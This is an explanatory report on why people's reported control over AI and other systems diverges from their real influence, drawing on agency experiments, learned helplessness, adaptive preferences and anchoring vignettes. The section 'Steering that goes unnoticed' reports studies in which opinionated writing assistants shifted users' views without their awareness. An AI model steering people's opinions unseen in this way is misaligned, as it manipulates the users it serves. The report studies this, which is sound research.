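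Ueda and colleagues explain this with the comparator account. When the computer improves people's performance modestly, the result is close enough to what they expect from their own movements that they take the credit. When it does nearly everything, the cursor stays on the target even though their hands are clearly making mistakes, and they stop taking the credit. If this is right, the point at which felt control falls should depend on how well people can predict the result. Ueda and colleagues suggest that someone steering a tanker, which responds slowly, might go on feeling in control beyond 90% automation. A person who asks an AI agent to book a hotel can predict even less of the result, so she has fewer signs that the choice was not hers.

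### Why the autopilot lowered felt control

In the flight simulator, people felt less in control with each step the autopilot took over. With the joystick, people's sense of control held up until the assistance was doing almost everything. The obvious explanation is that the people in the simulator knew what the autopilot was doing, while the people with the joystick did not know they had help.

Hiding the assistance can't fully explain why people report more control. Oishi and colleagues describe a follow-up to the dot experiment in which Inoue and colleagues (2017) told participants before each trial whether the computer would help. Participants still felt more control with help than without. Wen and colleagues describe a similar result in a computer game whose players knew that lenient scoring had helped them.

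People can know that they are being helped without knowing what the help did. A participant in the flight simulator could have listed the steps that the autopilot had done for her. But someone who is told that the computer will help on the next trial can't tell which parts of a smooth run were its doing, and she seems to overestimate her own contribution.

How much people kept doing probably matters too. Ueda's participants had to move the joystick constantly, because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second. In the simulator, people did their few steps, if any, and then waited. The questions also differed. People in the simulator rated how strongly they felt they had *caused* the manoeuvre, while people in the dot and joystick experiments were asked whether something was *under their control*. A driver whose car corrects her steering may say, without contradicting herself,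 that the car was under her control the whole way and that she did not cause every correction. The drop in the mouse-aiming experiment was in time estimates, which hardly correlate with ratings.

None of these differences has been cleanly tested on its own, but together they suggest where AI is likely to inflate reported control. A person who sends one request and comes back an hour later is like the people who watched the autopilot. She knows she didn't do the work, and may well say so if asked about that task. A person who goes back and forth with a chatbot, rewording, rejecting and asking again, is more like the people with the joystick. She is busy throughout and the result keeps improving, but she can't see how much of the improvement came from her. She may also have more influence than the first person. The experiments imply only that her reported control would not fall much if she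 had less.

### Controls that do little

The psychologist Ellen Langer made the illusion of control famous. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defines it as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify, and predicts that people will fall for it when a game of chance looks like a game of skill. In one of her studies, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others were given one. When asked what they would sell it back for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of her studies, in which participants learned about their ticket either over several days or all at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned gradually, 64% kept their ticket, against 32% of the rest.

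Both results are less secure than their fame suggests, and choosing something does not reliably make people think they control it. A person may ask a high price for a ticket she chose because she likes it, or because she expects to feel foolish if it wins for somebody else, without believing that her choice affects the draw. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) began their research expecting the effect of choice to be robust. They now argue that the illusion rarely appears in well-controlled experiments, and that where it does, some participants already believed that the supposedly identical options were different. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes Kühberger and colleagues, who in 1995 reported that four experiments meant to replicate Langer's effect and a related one had all failed.

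An on-screen control that looks like it works suggests influence more strongly than a choice of lottery ticket does, because it implies a specific effect. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied people using a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a social media feed were. In one version, the slider shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the posts did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

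That study measured satisfaction, though it is often cited as evidence about felt control. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They gave 762 US adults a minute to browse a Twitter feed. Some had a working popularity slider, some a fake one, some a button that swapped the first two threads, and the rest no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the earlier study. One possible reason is that the earlier study showed people ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider gave them the real benefit of fresh posts. In the later study, people could see more posts by scrolling.

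Only 28% of the people with a fake slider touched it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised a person's chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, so the inflation was small. The estimated increase in the odds of feeling in control was a factor of about 1.5 for the fake slider and 1.3 for the working one, and the plausible ranges overlap almost completely. These ratings therefore give no sign that people could tell a slider that gave them influence from one that didn't. However, people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have been more inclined to feel in control anyway. The researchers adjusted for a general tendency of this kind, using three questionnaire items.

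In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, people who had a slider but didn't use it also reported more control than people without one, though they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues think these people took "I felt in control" to mean that they could change the feed, while people who used the slider took it to mean that they had changed it. Answers to a national survey question about control can't show which meaning people had in mind either.

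False impressions of control can affect what people do. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which some Facebook users believed that opting out of personalised advertising also stopped the company from tracking them. They also cite research in which people disclosed more about themselves when they had finer control over who saw the information.

### A plan that people rarely changed

An AI agent can offer real controls that its users hardly use. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an agent for Microsoft Excel. One started work as soon as the user typed a request. The other had a "Plan Mode", in which the agent asked clarifying questions and then showed a short list of steps. The user could edit or reorder the steps, or run only some of them, before the agent changed the spreadsheet. Each of 24 people did one task with each version, such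 as drawing up a household budget or picking a film from a table of data.

Two of the 24 participants edited the plan in the interface, and six ran part of it. Counting requests typed into the chat, ten changed the agent's first plan in some way, and the other 14 accepted it unchanged. Yet 14 of the 24 praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan as a way to control or steer the agent. In a questionnaire comparing the versions, participants tended to say that they could steer Plan Mode better, and that the version without a plan was the one that had steered them towards its own goals. The finished spreadsheets had similar features, and people expressed about as many separate requirements with each version (6.5 and 6.4 on average). Kumar and colleagues note a similar pattern in a study of data analysis, where tools for steering the AI left performance unchanged but made people feel more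 in control.

This sense of control was not necessarily an illusion, because the edit button worked, unlike the fake slider. A participant who wanted to drop the category for debt payments from her budget could have deleted that step. A control that nobody uses can still give people a great deal of influence, as the brake does on a straight road, but only if they would notice when they needed it. A plan of seven short sentences shows that there will be a table of expenses, but it may not show how the agent will sort them. If the participant cares about the sorting and learns of it too late to change it, the edit button gave her less influence than it seemed to.

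The study doesn't show how much of the control people reported was real. Plan Mode's budgets could have suited their owners better even though the features were similar, but when people rated the spreadsheets, 22 of 24 were very satisfied with the one from Plan Mode and 23 with the other. The Plan Mode tutorial also demonstrated its buttons, while the tutorial for the other version covered only a familiar chat window. This could have suggested to participants that Plan Mode was the version with the controls. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since released the feature in Excel.

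### Steering that goes unnoticed

Besides helping people reach goals they already have, an assistant can change what they want to say. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant that used the language model GPT-3 to suggest how to continue and was set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the views they gave in a questionnaire about social media afterwards.

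Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on several social and political issues. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not realise that its suggestions were biased or that they had been swayed. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing shifted attitudes more than similar arguments presented as plain text. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards did not reduce the shift. Inoue and colleagues similarly found with the dot that telling people about the help did not stop them from taking credit for it.

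These experiments measured the writers' attitudes and awareness, but not how much control they thought they had. It seems reasonable to infer that they would also have overstated their control, since a person who thinks an opinion is her own has no reason to credit the assistant with any part of it.

These results also expose a gap in the definition of actual influence. A writer could have rejected every suggestion and typed her own sentences, so her post would have been different if she had wanted to argue something else. By that test she had nearly full influence over the post, and she would be right to report full control. But the assistant had shifted what she wanted to argue. Her influence is high when measured against her wishes at the end of the session, because the assistant helped to form them, and lower when measured against the views she held at the start. Questions asked only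 afterwards cannot recover those earlier views. A study can account for them by recording people's views first, or by comparing people who used the assistant with people who wrote alone, as Jakesch and colleagues did.

The spreadsheet agent may have steered people more gently, through its choice of questions. In Plan Mode, participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 37% of new requirements came up in those answers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the finished spreadsheets depended heavily on what the agent treated as important, because people answered its questions and then mostly accepted its plan. Still, 16 of the 24 participants said that they, not the agent, were creatively responsible for the spreadsheet, compared with 14 for the version without a plan. The woman with the wedding trip could be in the same position. If the agent asks whether she wants breakfast and a late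 check-out, she will remember that it consulted her, but she may not think about noise from the main road until she is at the hotel.

### Satisfied users who do not feel in control

People who are satisfied with a chatbot don't always feel in control of it, which suggests that success doesn't always produce a feeling of control. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them students and two thirds daily users. On a five-point scale, their satisfaction averaged 4.22 and their sense of control 3.33. About 78% were satisfied, but only 45% agreed that they felt in control. The two ratings correlated at 0.32, so satisfaction accounts for about a tenth of the variance in felt control.

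Noise in the answers makes the correlation between satisfaction and felt control look weaker than it is. Pyae measured satisfaction with two questions and reports a reliability of 0.90, but he asked only one question about control, so the reliability of that measure is unknown. If it were 0.6, correcting for noise would raise the correlation from 0.32 to 0.32 / √(0.90 × 0.6), or about 0.44. That is a moderate correlation, and some of it may come only from the habit of giving similar answers throughout a questionnaire. Satisfaction probably raises felt control, but many satisfied users do not feel in control.

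The survey does not show that the users' ratings of control were accurate, because Pyae had no record of what their chatbots did. An average of 3.33 would still be inflated if their actual influence deserved a 2. The gap does rule out the simplest version of the worry, that a useful assistant is enough to make people say they are in charge. The sample may also have been harder to fool than most. Nearly half studied or worked in computing, two thirds double-checked the chatbot's answers before acting on them, and many described wrong calculations and invented references. People who regularly catch a machine's mistakes have a kind of evidence that the students in the dot experiment lacked.

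Users who were comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong also felt more in control (a correlation of 0.30), whereas double-checking its answers was almost unrelated to feeling in control (0.06). This fits the joystick experiments, in which people who kept acting on the machine kept feeling in control, although it is equally possible that people who feel in control are quicker to object. Pyae suspects that satisfied users miss having their actions change what the chatbot does. Several said they wanted their corrections to last, so that the chatbot would not repeat the mistake. A chatbot that kept to their corrections would give them more influence, and they would probably notice. One that only promised to remember might make them feel just as much in control for a while, like the slider that shuffled the feed.

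## How resignation lowers reported control, and how it can hide a loss

Help from a machine can raise reported control above actual influence, but discouragement can lower it below. The model's term for this shortfall is resignation deflation, or *d*. A person who has failed many times to change something may conclude that she cannot change it and go on saying so after it has become possible. But resignation develops over time, and someone who has fully accepted a loss may stop reporting it.

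### Learning that nothing works

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the best-known evidence, which comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. In 1967 Seligman and Maier gave one group of dogs electric shocks that a dog could end by pressing a panel. They paired each dog in a second group with one from the first, so that its shocks started and stopped at the same moments, but it could do nothing to end them. A third group received no shocks. Later the researchers put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled their shocks and the dogs that had received none learned to jump, but those without control mostly failed to learn. Because both shocked groups had received identical shocks, only the difference in control could explain the failure.

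Seligman and Maier argued that animals learn how much their actions matter by comparing two probabilities:

contingency = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

If nothing a dog can do changes the chance that a shock will stop, the dog has no control over the shock. According to the theory of learned helplessness, the dog learns this and expects the same in the next place, so it doesn't try to escape.

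Experiments on people followed in the early 1970s. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health*, a review that also covers research on humans, describes an experiment in which some participants could switch off an unpleasant noise by pushing a button, while for others the button did nothing. In a later test, only the participants whose button had worked tried to stop the noise. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, another review, describes the result as a perceived lack of control where control might still be possible, which is what a large *d* represents in the model.

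Baratta and colleagues now think that the original theory had the explanation backwards. Experiments on rats suggest that prolonged shock by itself activates serotonin cells in the brainstem, which makes the animals passive. If a rat can end the shocks, its prefrontal cortex detects the control and quiets those cells. So passivity is the default response to long adversity, and animals learn control rather than helplessness. Rats that had controllable shocks in adolescence were still protected against the effects of uncontrollable ones eight weeks later, whereas the dogs' helplessness wore off within two or three days. This protection appeared in male rats. Females learned to end the shocks just as well but gained no protection, apparently because they learned the response as a habit.

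Under the first theory, people learn helplessness from failed attempts, but if they instead learn control, as the second theory holds, having few chances to exercise it is also a risk. A man who has argued with his bank and his landlord many times might then give up less easily than one who has always left this to an agent. This is speculation, because the experiments used pain and noise, not services that act for people. They also measured whether animals and people tried to escape, not how much control people said they had.

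### When giving up makes the answer true

Discouragement can lower people's actual influence as well as the control they report. A dog that has stopped trying to escape shocks could still do so by jumping, but its wish for them to end makes no difference because it no longer leads the dog to act.

The discouraged employee in the model had an influence of 55 and felt control of 30. As long as she still objects when something matters to her, her answer is too low. If she stops objecting because it seems pointless, her influence falls towards 30, *d* shrinks towards zero, and her unchanged answer becomes accurate. She still underestimates the influence she would have if she objected.

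Online privacy offers a familiar example of resignation. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) use "digital resignation" to describe what happens when people want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to. Such a person may never open their privacy settings because doing so seems futile. Draper and Turow regard this resignation as a rational response to surveillance by companies, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the sense of helplessness.

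On that view, resigned users may be right, unlike the dogs. If a company would collect the same data whatever settings a user chose, she is right to report little control, and she loses nothing by ignoring the settings. If the settings would have worked, she underrates what she could do. She gives the same answer and leaves the settings unchanged in both cases. To find out which case applies, somebody has to change the settings and see what the company then collects.

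In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper also said that feeling powerless can discourage collective as well as individual action on privacy. No single user would notice this harm. A user may be right that her own complaint would achieve nothing, even though ten thousand complaints might have an effect.

When people tell chatbots sensitive things, it can be hard to know whether they are resigned to it or have agreed to a trade. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what people want to hand over to AI agents, cites research on users who accepted sharing such information as a fair exchange for the help they got. Those users misunderstood what happened to the information, so they didn't know what they were giving up. A researcher can therefore learn little from their acceptance about how much control they had.

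### Are the low answers the realistic ones?

Discouraged people may judge their control most accurately, since help inflates felt control and most people like to take credit. Psychologists call a version of this idea depressive realism. It goes back to a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, described in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012). Students chose whether to press a button, which had no effect on whether a light came on. Mildly depressed students noticed this better than the others, who claimed control they did not have.

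Blanco and colleagues suspected that the depressed students had pressed less. In their own version, 49 students tried to make a flash appear on a screen by pressing the space bar. The instructions described a quick flash as a success, and the computer had fixed in advance which 38 of the 50 flashes would come quickly. A student who pressed on 90% of trials would see about 34 successes after pressing and would have only five trials to learn what happened without a press. A student who pressed on 30% would see about 11 successes after pressing and would have 35 trials without a press in which to see that quick flashes came just as often.

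Students with more depressive symptoms claimed less control, although the link fell just short of statistical significance (a standardised coefficient of −0.27). They also pressed less. When Blanco and colleagues accounted for pressing, the coefficient shrank to −0.06. In a further study of 198 people, they used instructions to change how often people pressed, and symptoms no longer predicted how much control people claimed. So the more depressed students claimed less control because pressing less gave them better evidence, not because they had better judgement.

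Passivity helps people report their control accurately only when they have little or none, because someone who always answers "little" is right whenever the true amount is small. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), patients with major depression underestimated their control when they had some. They were also less likely than other people to overestimate it when they had none, but largely because they thought they had received fewer rewards.

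The nondepressed students may not even have been wrong. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, Msetfi and colleagues found the effect only when the pauses between trials were long and the light came on often. During the pauses, the light never came on and nobody could press the button. Suppose the light comes on in 15 of 20 trials with a press and 15 of 20 without, so the contingency is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. If a student counts the pauses as another 60 occasions with no press and no light, the second probability falls to 15/80, or about 0.19, and the contingency rises to 0.56. Her statistics are then sound, but she still has no influence in the sense used here, because wanting the light off would not have kept it off.

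Later reviews give the original claim little support. A meta-analysis of 75 studies with 7,305 participants found that depressed and nondepressed people were both too optimistic, by 0.14 and 0.29 standard deviations respectively. The overall realism effect was small, at 0.07, and only 0.03 in studies that had an objective standard for checking people's judgements. A smaller meta-analysis, of 16 studies that used tasks like the one with the light, did find depressed people more accurate, but this depended on how much control people actually had.

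Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tried to repeat the 1979 experiment with samples of 246 and 134 people and also failed to find the effect. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* reports that people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in one sample, while symptoms predicted no particular bias in the other. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* notes that it is debatable whether this was a direct replication. The newest meta-analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (2026), attributes the mixed findings to differences between tasks. It also found that studies which did not mention depressive realism more often reported that depression distorts judgement, so researchers' expectations may be affecting the results too.

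Most of this research concerns mild depressive symptoms, often in students, which differ from resignation about one's data or job. But it gives no reason to trust a low rating of control more than a high one.

### A large drop in minutes

Reported control can also fall without any failure or long discouragement. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read short descriptions asking them to imagine that their country handled tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions in a certain way. Some described officials doing the work by hand, slowly and with mistakes. Others described an AI system that did it faster and more cheaply. A further set added a drawback to the AI version: the state had become dependent on the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how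 it reached them.

After each description, people rated two statements from 1 to 7: "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". They also rated their trust in the government.

| Description | Loss of control (1 to 7) | Trust in government (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.1 | 3.2 |
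| AI does it, benefits only | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| AI, and the state depends on it | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| AI, and people can hardly challenge it | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| AI, and nobody can see how it decides | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Wuttke and colleagues count answers above the midpoint as reporting a lack of control. The share of such answers was 45.4% when the description had officials doing the work and 81.6% when it had the state depending on AI. Participants were randomly assigned a description, and the government was the same for everyone. The same person could even give different answers to the same two statements within the survey, which typically took six and a half minutes, though nobody's influence over the British state could have changed in that time.

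Respondents may have been answering about the imagined country. The statements contain the phrase "in this country", and respondents had just read about the imagined country, where an AI ran the tax office. A pre-test with 301 other people supports this reading. Those who had read about dependence agreed much more than those who had read about officials that the government "could no longer function effectively without relying on AI systems" (by 1.57 points on average). Few of them can have come to believe in half a minute that this was already true of Britain. If the respondents were judging the imagined country, their answers may have been sensible, because its citizens would have less control.

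Read this way, the 81.6% is a conditional forecast. Wuttke and colleagues use it similarly, treating the descriptions as a stand-in for a future in which the public has learned more about the drawbacks of AI. The quality of the forecast depends on the descriptions, which were bleak. In one, the tax authority was "at the mercy of the AI system".

Mood probably contributed as well. The three drawbacks are different, yet they raised the sense of lost control by almost the same amount. In the pre-test, each also affected beliefs about the others. For example, reading about dependence on AI raised people's belief that government decisions were hard to scrutinise by 0.83 points, while reading about that problem itself raised it by 1.00. People may have reasoned that the problems go together, or they may have been alarmed and rated everything worse. Asking the same people again a few weeks later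 would help, because alarm should fade faster than a considered opinion. It would also help to ask separately about control today, control in the country described and control expected in ten years.

National surveys face the same difficulty, with news reports in place of the descriptions. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* summarises research in which believing that AI destroys more jobs than it creates made people less satisfied with democracy and less likely to join political debates about technology. The university notes that AI had so far had only a limited effect on the labour market. If worry alone can have these effects, frightening headlines could lower reported control from one year to the next even if people's influence stayed the same. Some worried people might also withdraw from politics, which would reduce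 their actual influence.

### Three nurses with little say

Suppose an AI system draws up the rota at a hospital, and three nurses say in a survey that they have little say over their working hours. Ruth asked for Fridays off in her first two months and the system refused both times, so she never asked again. The hospital has since changed the settings, and the system now grants most requests on her ward. Daniel does not mind when he works. He ticked a box to accept whatever shifts the system gives him, and he can untick it at any time. Meera works on an understaffed ward and asks for changes every month, but her requests make no difference to her shifts.

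Meera's report is accurate. Ruth has given up, and her report is accurate only as long as she doesn't ask. Daniel has more influence than he reports, because if he had wanted a particular Friday off, he would have asked and got it. He reports less because he took the question to be about who draws up the rota, not because he is discouraged. Similarly, some people with an unused slider and others who had moved it seemed to mean different things by "control".

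| Follow-up question | Ruth | Daniel | Meera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like more say? | Yes | No | Yes |
| When did you last ask for a change? | Two years ago | Never | Last month |
| Would it make a difference if you asked now? | No | Yes | No |
| *What the hospital's records show about requests on the ward* | *Mostly granted* | *Mostly granted* | *Mostly refused* |

Asking people whether they want more say, as Pew did about AI, distinguishes Daniel from Ruth and Meera. Asking about their last attempt distinguishes Ruth from Meera, although a recent failure does not prove that the next request will fail. Ruth and Meera can't be distinguished by asking whether a request would make a difference, because both sincerely say no. Only the records, or a new request from Ruth, could show that one of them is mistaken.

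Surveys of what people want to delegate help show where Daniel's position is common. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of them. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers, "a lot" in 26% and "none" in 16%. On a scale from 0 to 4, they wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Someone who reports little control over a train booking is therefore more likely to be content to delegate than someone who reports little control over counselling.

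People can want an AI system to do the work without wanting it to make the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times, but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Participants explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision in only 8.8% of the written answers, but in two thirds they asked the AI to help, suggest or work alongside them, which usually leaves the person in charge. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a study by Shao and colleagues in which, for nearly half of 844 work tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered necessary. If such workers later report having little say, few of them will be like Daniel.

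The survey by Wheeler and colleagues could identify someone like Ruth with one more answer option. People who wanted a lot of automation chose their reasons from a list that included saving time, avoiding tedious work and reducing stress, but not the feeling that keeping the task was pointless because AI would take it over anyway. Someone who felt that way would have had to write it under "other" or tick "reducing stress". The participants were probably also less resigned than most people, since 62% had a positive attitude to AI and the tasks were hypothetical.

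### Wanting less

People who have lost control may no longer want it back, though these follow-up questions assume they do. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the term adaptive preference formation for this process, in which people's wants adjust, without their noticing, to what they can get. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

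In a related argument about poverty, the economist Amartya Sen said that people who live with lasting deprivation often come to terms with it and want only what seems feasible, so a measure based on their satisfaction makes their lives look better than they are. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows reported far less ill health than widowers, but Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier.

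The same could happen to the woman with the wedding trip. She likes small hotels away from the main road, but her agent keeps booking chain hotels. This annoys her at first, and she says she has little control over where she stays. She does not know how to change the agent's ranking, so she leaves it alone. After a dozen trips she has stopped thinking about small hotels. The agent books what she expects and nothing goes against her wishes, so she concludes that she is in control, like the students who got their dot to the square.

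Suppose that, on the invented scale from 0 to 100, her influence over her hotels was 50 when she booked them herself and is 35 now that the agent does it. While she is annoyed, discouragement makes her feel 5 points less in control than she is, so her sense of control is 30 and she answers "not too much". Once she no longer misses small hotels, her discouragement is gone, and getting everything she still wants makes her feel 15 points more in control than she is. Her sense of control is then 50, and she answers "some", as she did before she had an agent. A survey would record a fall and then a full recovery, although her influence stayed at 35.

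Resignation can therefore bias an answer in either direction, depending on how far it has gone. A person who still wants what she has given up on reports too little control, and one who has stopped wanting it may report too much. In a population with many of both, the errors could cancel, and the average would look right for the wrong reasons. A question about whether people want more control would not help, because the woman would now say that she is comfortable, just as Daniel does. (She might also have kept her wish for small hotels and lowered her idea of what counts as "some" control, but that is a change in how she uses the scale.)

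People can want less control for reasons other than adaptation. A traveler may have discovered that she sleeps better in chain hotels, in which case her wants have changed because she knows more. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task, by about 0.16 points on the five-step scale. They may have learned that AI does the task well or got used to having no part in it, or people who like delegating may have started using AI earlier.

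Preferences recorded before people come to rely on agents would at least give researchers a baseline, so surveys like this one are worth keeping even though their tasks are hypothetical. Another way to find out is to give the choice back. Suppose the agent asked the woman before her next trip whether she would prefer a chain hotel or a small one on a quiet street, at the same price. If she took the small one, she still wanted that kind of hotel. If she took the chain hotel, she might have learned to prefer it or merely got used to it, and a researcher would need to see what she chose after a few nights in small hotels.

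## How people and periods differ in their use of the answer scale

Surveys do not define how much control counts as "some", so respondents must decide for themselves. In the model of reported control, a respondent chooses an answer by comparing the control she feels with private thresholds. Scale shift is a difference in those thresholds between people, or in one person over time. It can make comparisons of reported control misleading even when everyone's felt control is accurate.

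### The same feeling, different answers

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) use age to illustrate the problem in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Suppose a survey asked people whether they were elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children, instead of asking for their date of birth. A 45-year-old woman might tick "elderly" in a country where few people grow old, but she would probably tick "middle-aged" in the United States, even though she knows her exact age in both places. A researcher who had only these answers could easily conclude that the country where people die younger had the older population.

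King and colleagues also quote Amartya Sen on illness in India. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state and report by far the most illness. People in Bihar have short lives and poor medical care, and report the least illness. Americans report even more illness than Keralites. Better diagnosis probably explains some of this, since people can only report illnesses they know they have, but people used to good health may also complain sooner. Comparing these reports with life expectancy reveals the error, but felt control has no equivalent check, so a misleading answer can go unnoticed.

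Shifts in how people use the scale can also distort trends. In the earlier example, felt control averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the roughly 16% of people below 40 report little or no control. Suppose that years with AI assistants lower people's standards, so that they count anything above 35 as "some" control. The share reporting little or no control then falls to about 7%, although nobody feels more in control than before. If average felt control also drops by 5 points, the share returns to 16%, and the survey shows no change even though people feel less in control.

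Standards could also rise. Someone who learns how closely an agent can follow detailed instructions may start to expect this, and answer "not too much" for a degree of control they once called "some". Survey results would then suggest a loss of control that had not happened. Nobody has established whether AI assistants change people's standards, or in which direction.

### Rating a man who has no clean water

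King and colleagues devised anchoring vignettes to measure these thresholds. They first asked respondents how much say they had in getting the government to deal with the issues they cared about, on a scale from 1 (no say at all) through little, some and a lot to 5 (unlimited say). Respondents then answered the same question about five invented people who all lacked clean drinking water.

| Invented person | Situation |
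|---|---|
| Alison | She and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the water and looks set to win |
| Imelda | She and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the parties before an election |
| Jane | An opposition party has promised to act, but she thinks it futile to vote for it because the government is certain to win |
| Toshiro | Local leaders could solve the problem but have said that industrial development matters more |
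| Moses | He can't vote, believes nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence |

Moses has the same amount of say no matter who reads about him. If one respondent rates his say as 1 and another rates it as 3, the difference should come from how they use the scale.

The simplest correction discards the number a respondent chose for herself and keeps only its position relative to her vignette ratings. Let *y* be her rating of herself and *z₁* to *z_J* her ratings of *J* vignettes, from least say to most. Her corrected score is then

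C = 1 if y < z₁, 2 if y = z₁, 3 if z₁ < y < z₂, and so on up to 2J + 1 if y > z_J

With one vignette, the corrected score is 1 if people rate themselves below the person in the vignette, 2 if they rate themselves the same, and 3 if they rate themselves above. Suppose person A rates herself 4 and Toshiro 5, while person B rates himself 2 and Toshiro 1. A reports more say than B on the raw answers, but her corrected score is 1 and his is 3, because she rates herself below Toshiro and he rates himself above.

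The method loses some information. A respondent may give two vignettes the same rating, or rank them differently from the researchers. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, which applies the correction to personality questionnaires, allows for both. If someone rates three vignettes 2, 2 and 4 and rates herself 2, her corrected score could be 2, 3 or 4. The method also gives the same score to everyone who places themselves below the lowest vignette, however far below it they feel.

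On a finer scale, such as the ten points of the World Values Survey, two vignettes can act like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. If people answered without random error, and stretched or shifted the scale evenly, a respondent's true level would be

level = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

where 0 is the level of the lower vignette and 1 that of the higher. Someone who rates the vignettes 2 and 8 and herself 5 is at 0.5. Someone who rates them 5 and 9 and himself 6 is at 0.25, although he picked the higher number.

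### China and Mexico

King and colleagues used these vignettes in surveys for the World Health Organization in 2002, with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted out their governing party in an election that international observers widely accepted as free and fair. Nothing like this had happened in China, yet the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans did.

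Mexico scores higher than China after the correction. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allows for random error and lets the thresholds vary with a person's country, age, sex and education. With this model, only some respondents need to answer the vignettes. A standard analysis without vignettes put China 0.67 above Mexico, while the model with vignettes put China 0.36 below, on a scale where the random error in people's perception of their own say has a standard deviation of 1. The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.09, so chance does not explain either result.

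Standards in Mexico and China were far apart. The published coefficients imply that a 40-year-old with eight years of schooling would place Moses close to the border between "no say" and "little say" in Mexico, but well inside "some say" in China.

By the same rough calculation, this Mexican respondent's own say is 0.57 and Moses's is 0.62. It is hard to believe that voters who had just removed a government had no more say than a man who can't vote. They may really have felt that powerless, or people may rate a fictional man's say more generously than their own. The corrected levels are therefore much less secure than the reversal between the countries, which still holds if Chinese and Mexican respondents were equally generous to Moses.

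China and Mexico are also an extreme case. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, measured how much vignette ratings depend on the respondent's country rather than on the person described:

R = (country variance + country-by-vignette variance) / (vignette variance + country variance + country-by-vignette variance)

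An *R* near 0 means that people in different countries rate the vignettes alike. *R* was 0.90 for the question about say in government, but 0.05 for ratings of democracy in African countries, at most 0.07 for political interest, and 0.11 in Lin and Lee's own survey, which asked people in nine European countries to place invented parties on a left-right scale. Differences in scale use are not always large enough to matter. *R* also rises when there is little difference between vignettes, and the five people without clean water were rather alike. In King and colleagues' model, Alison is only 0.66 above Moses, which is less than the typical random error in rating either of them.

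Eyesight can be tested independently, unlike how much say people have in government. King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and tested some of them with a standard eye chart. On average, the Chinese respondents saw at 6 metres what a person with normal sight sees at about 10.8 metres. For the Slovaks, the figure was about 8.0 metres. The uncorrected answers showed no difference between the countries, but after the vignette correction they showed clearly worse sight among the Chinese respondents, as the chart had.

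### What has to be true of the vignettes

King and colleagues name two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a person uses the same thresholds to rate herself as to rate the people in the vignettes. *Vignette equivalence* means that, apart from random error, everyone understands the situation in a vignette in the same way. Respondents may disagree about whether Moses has "little" or "some" say, but they must understand his situation in the same way.

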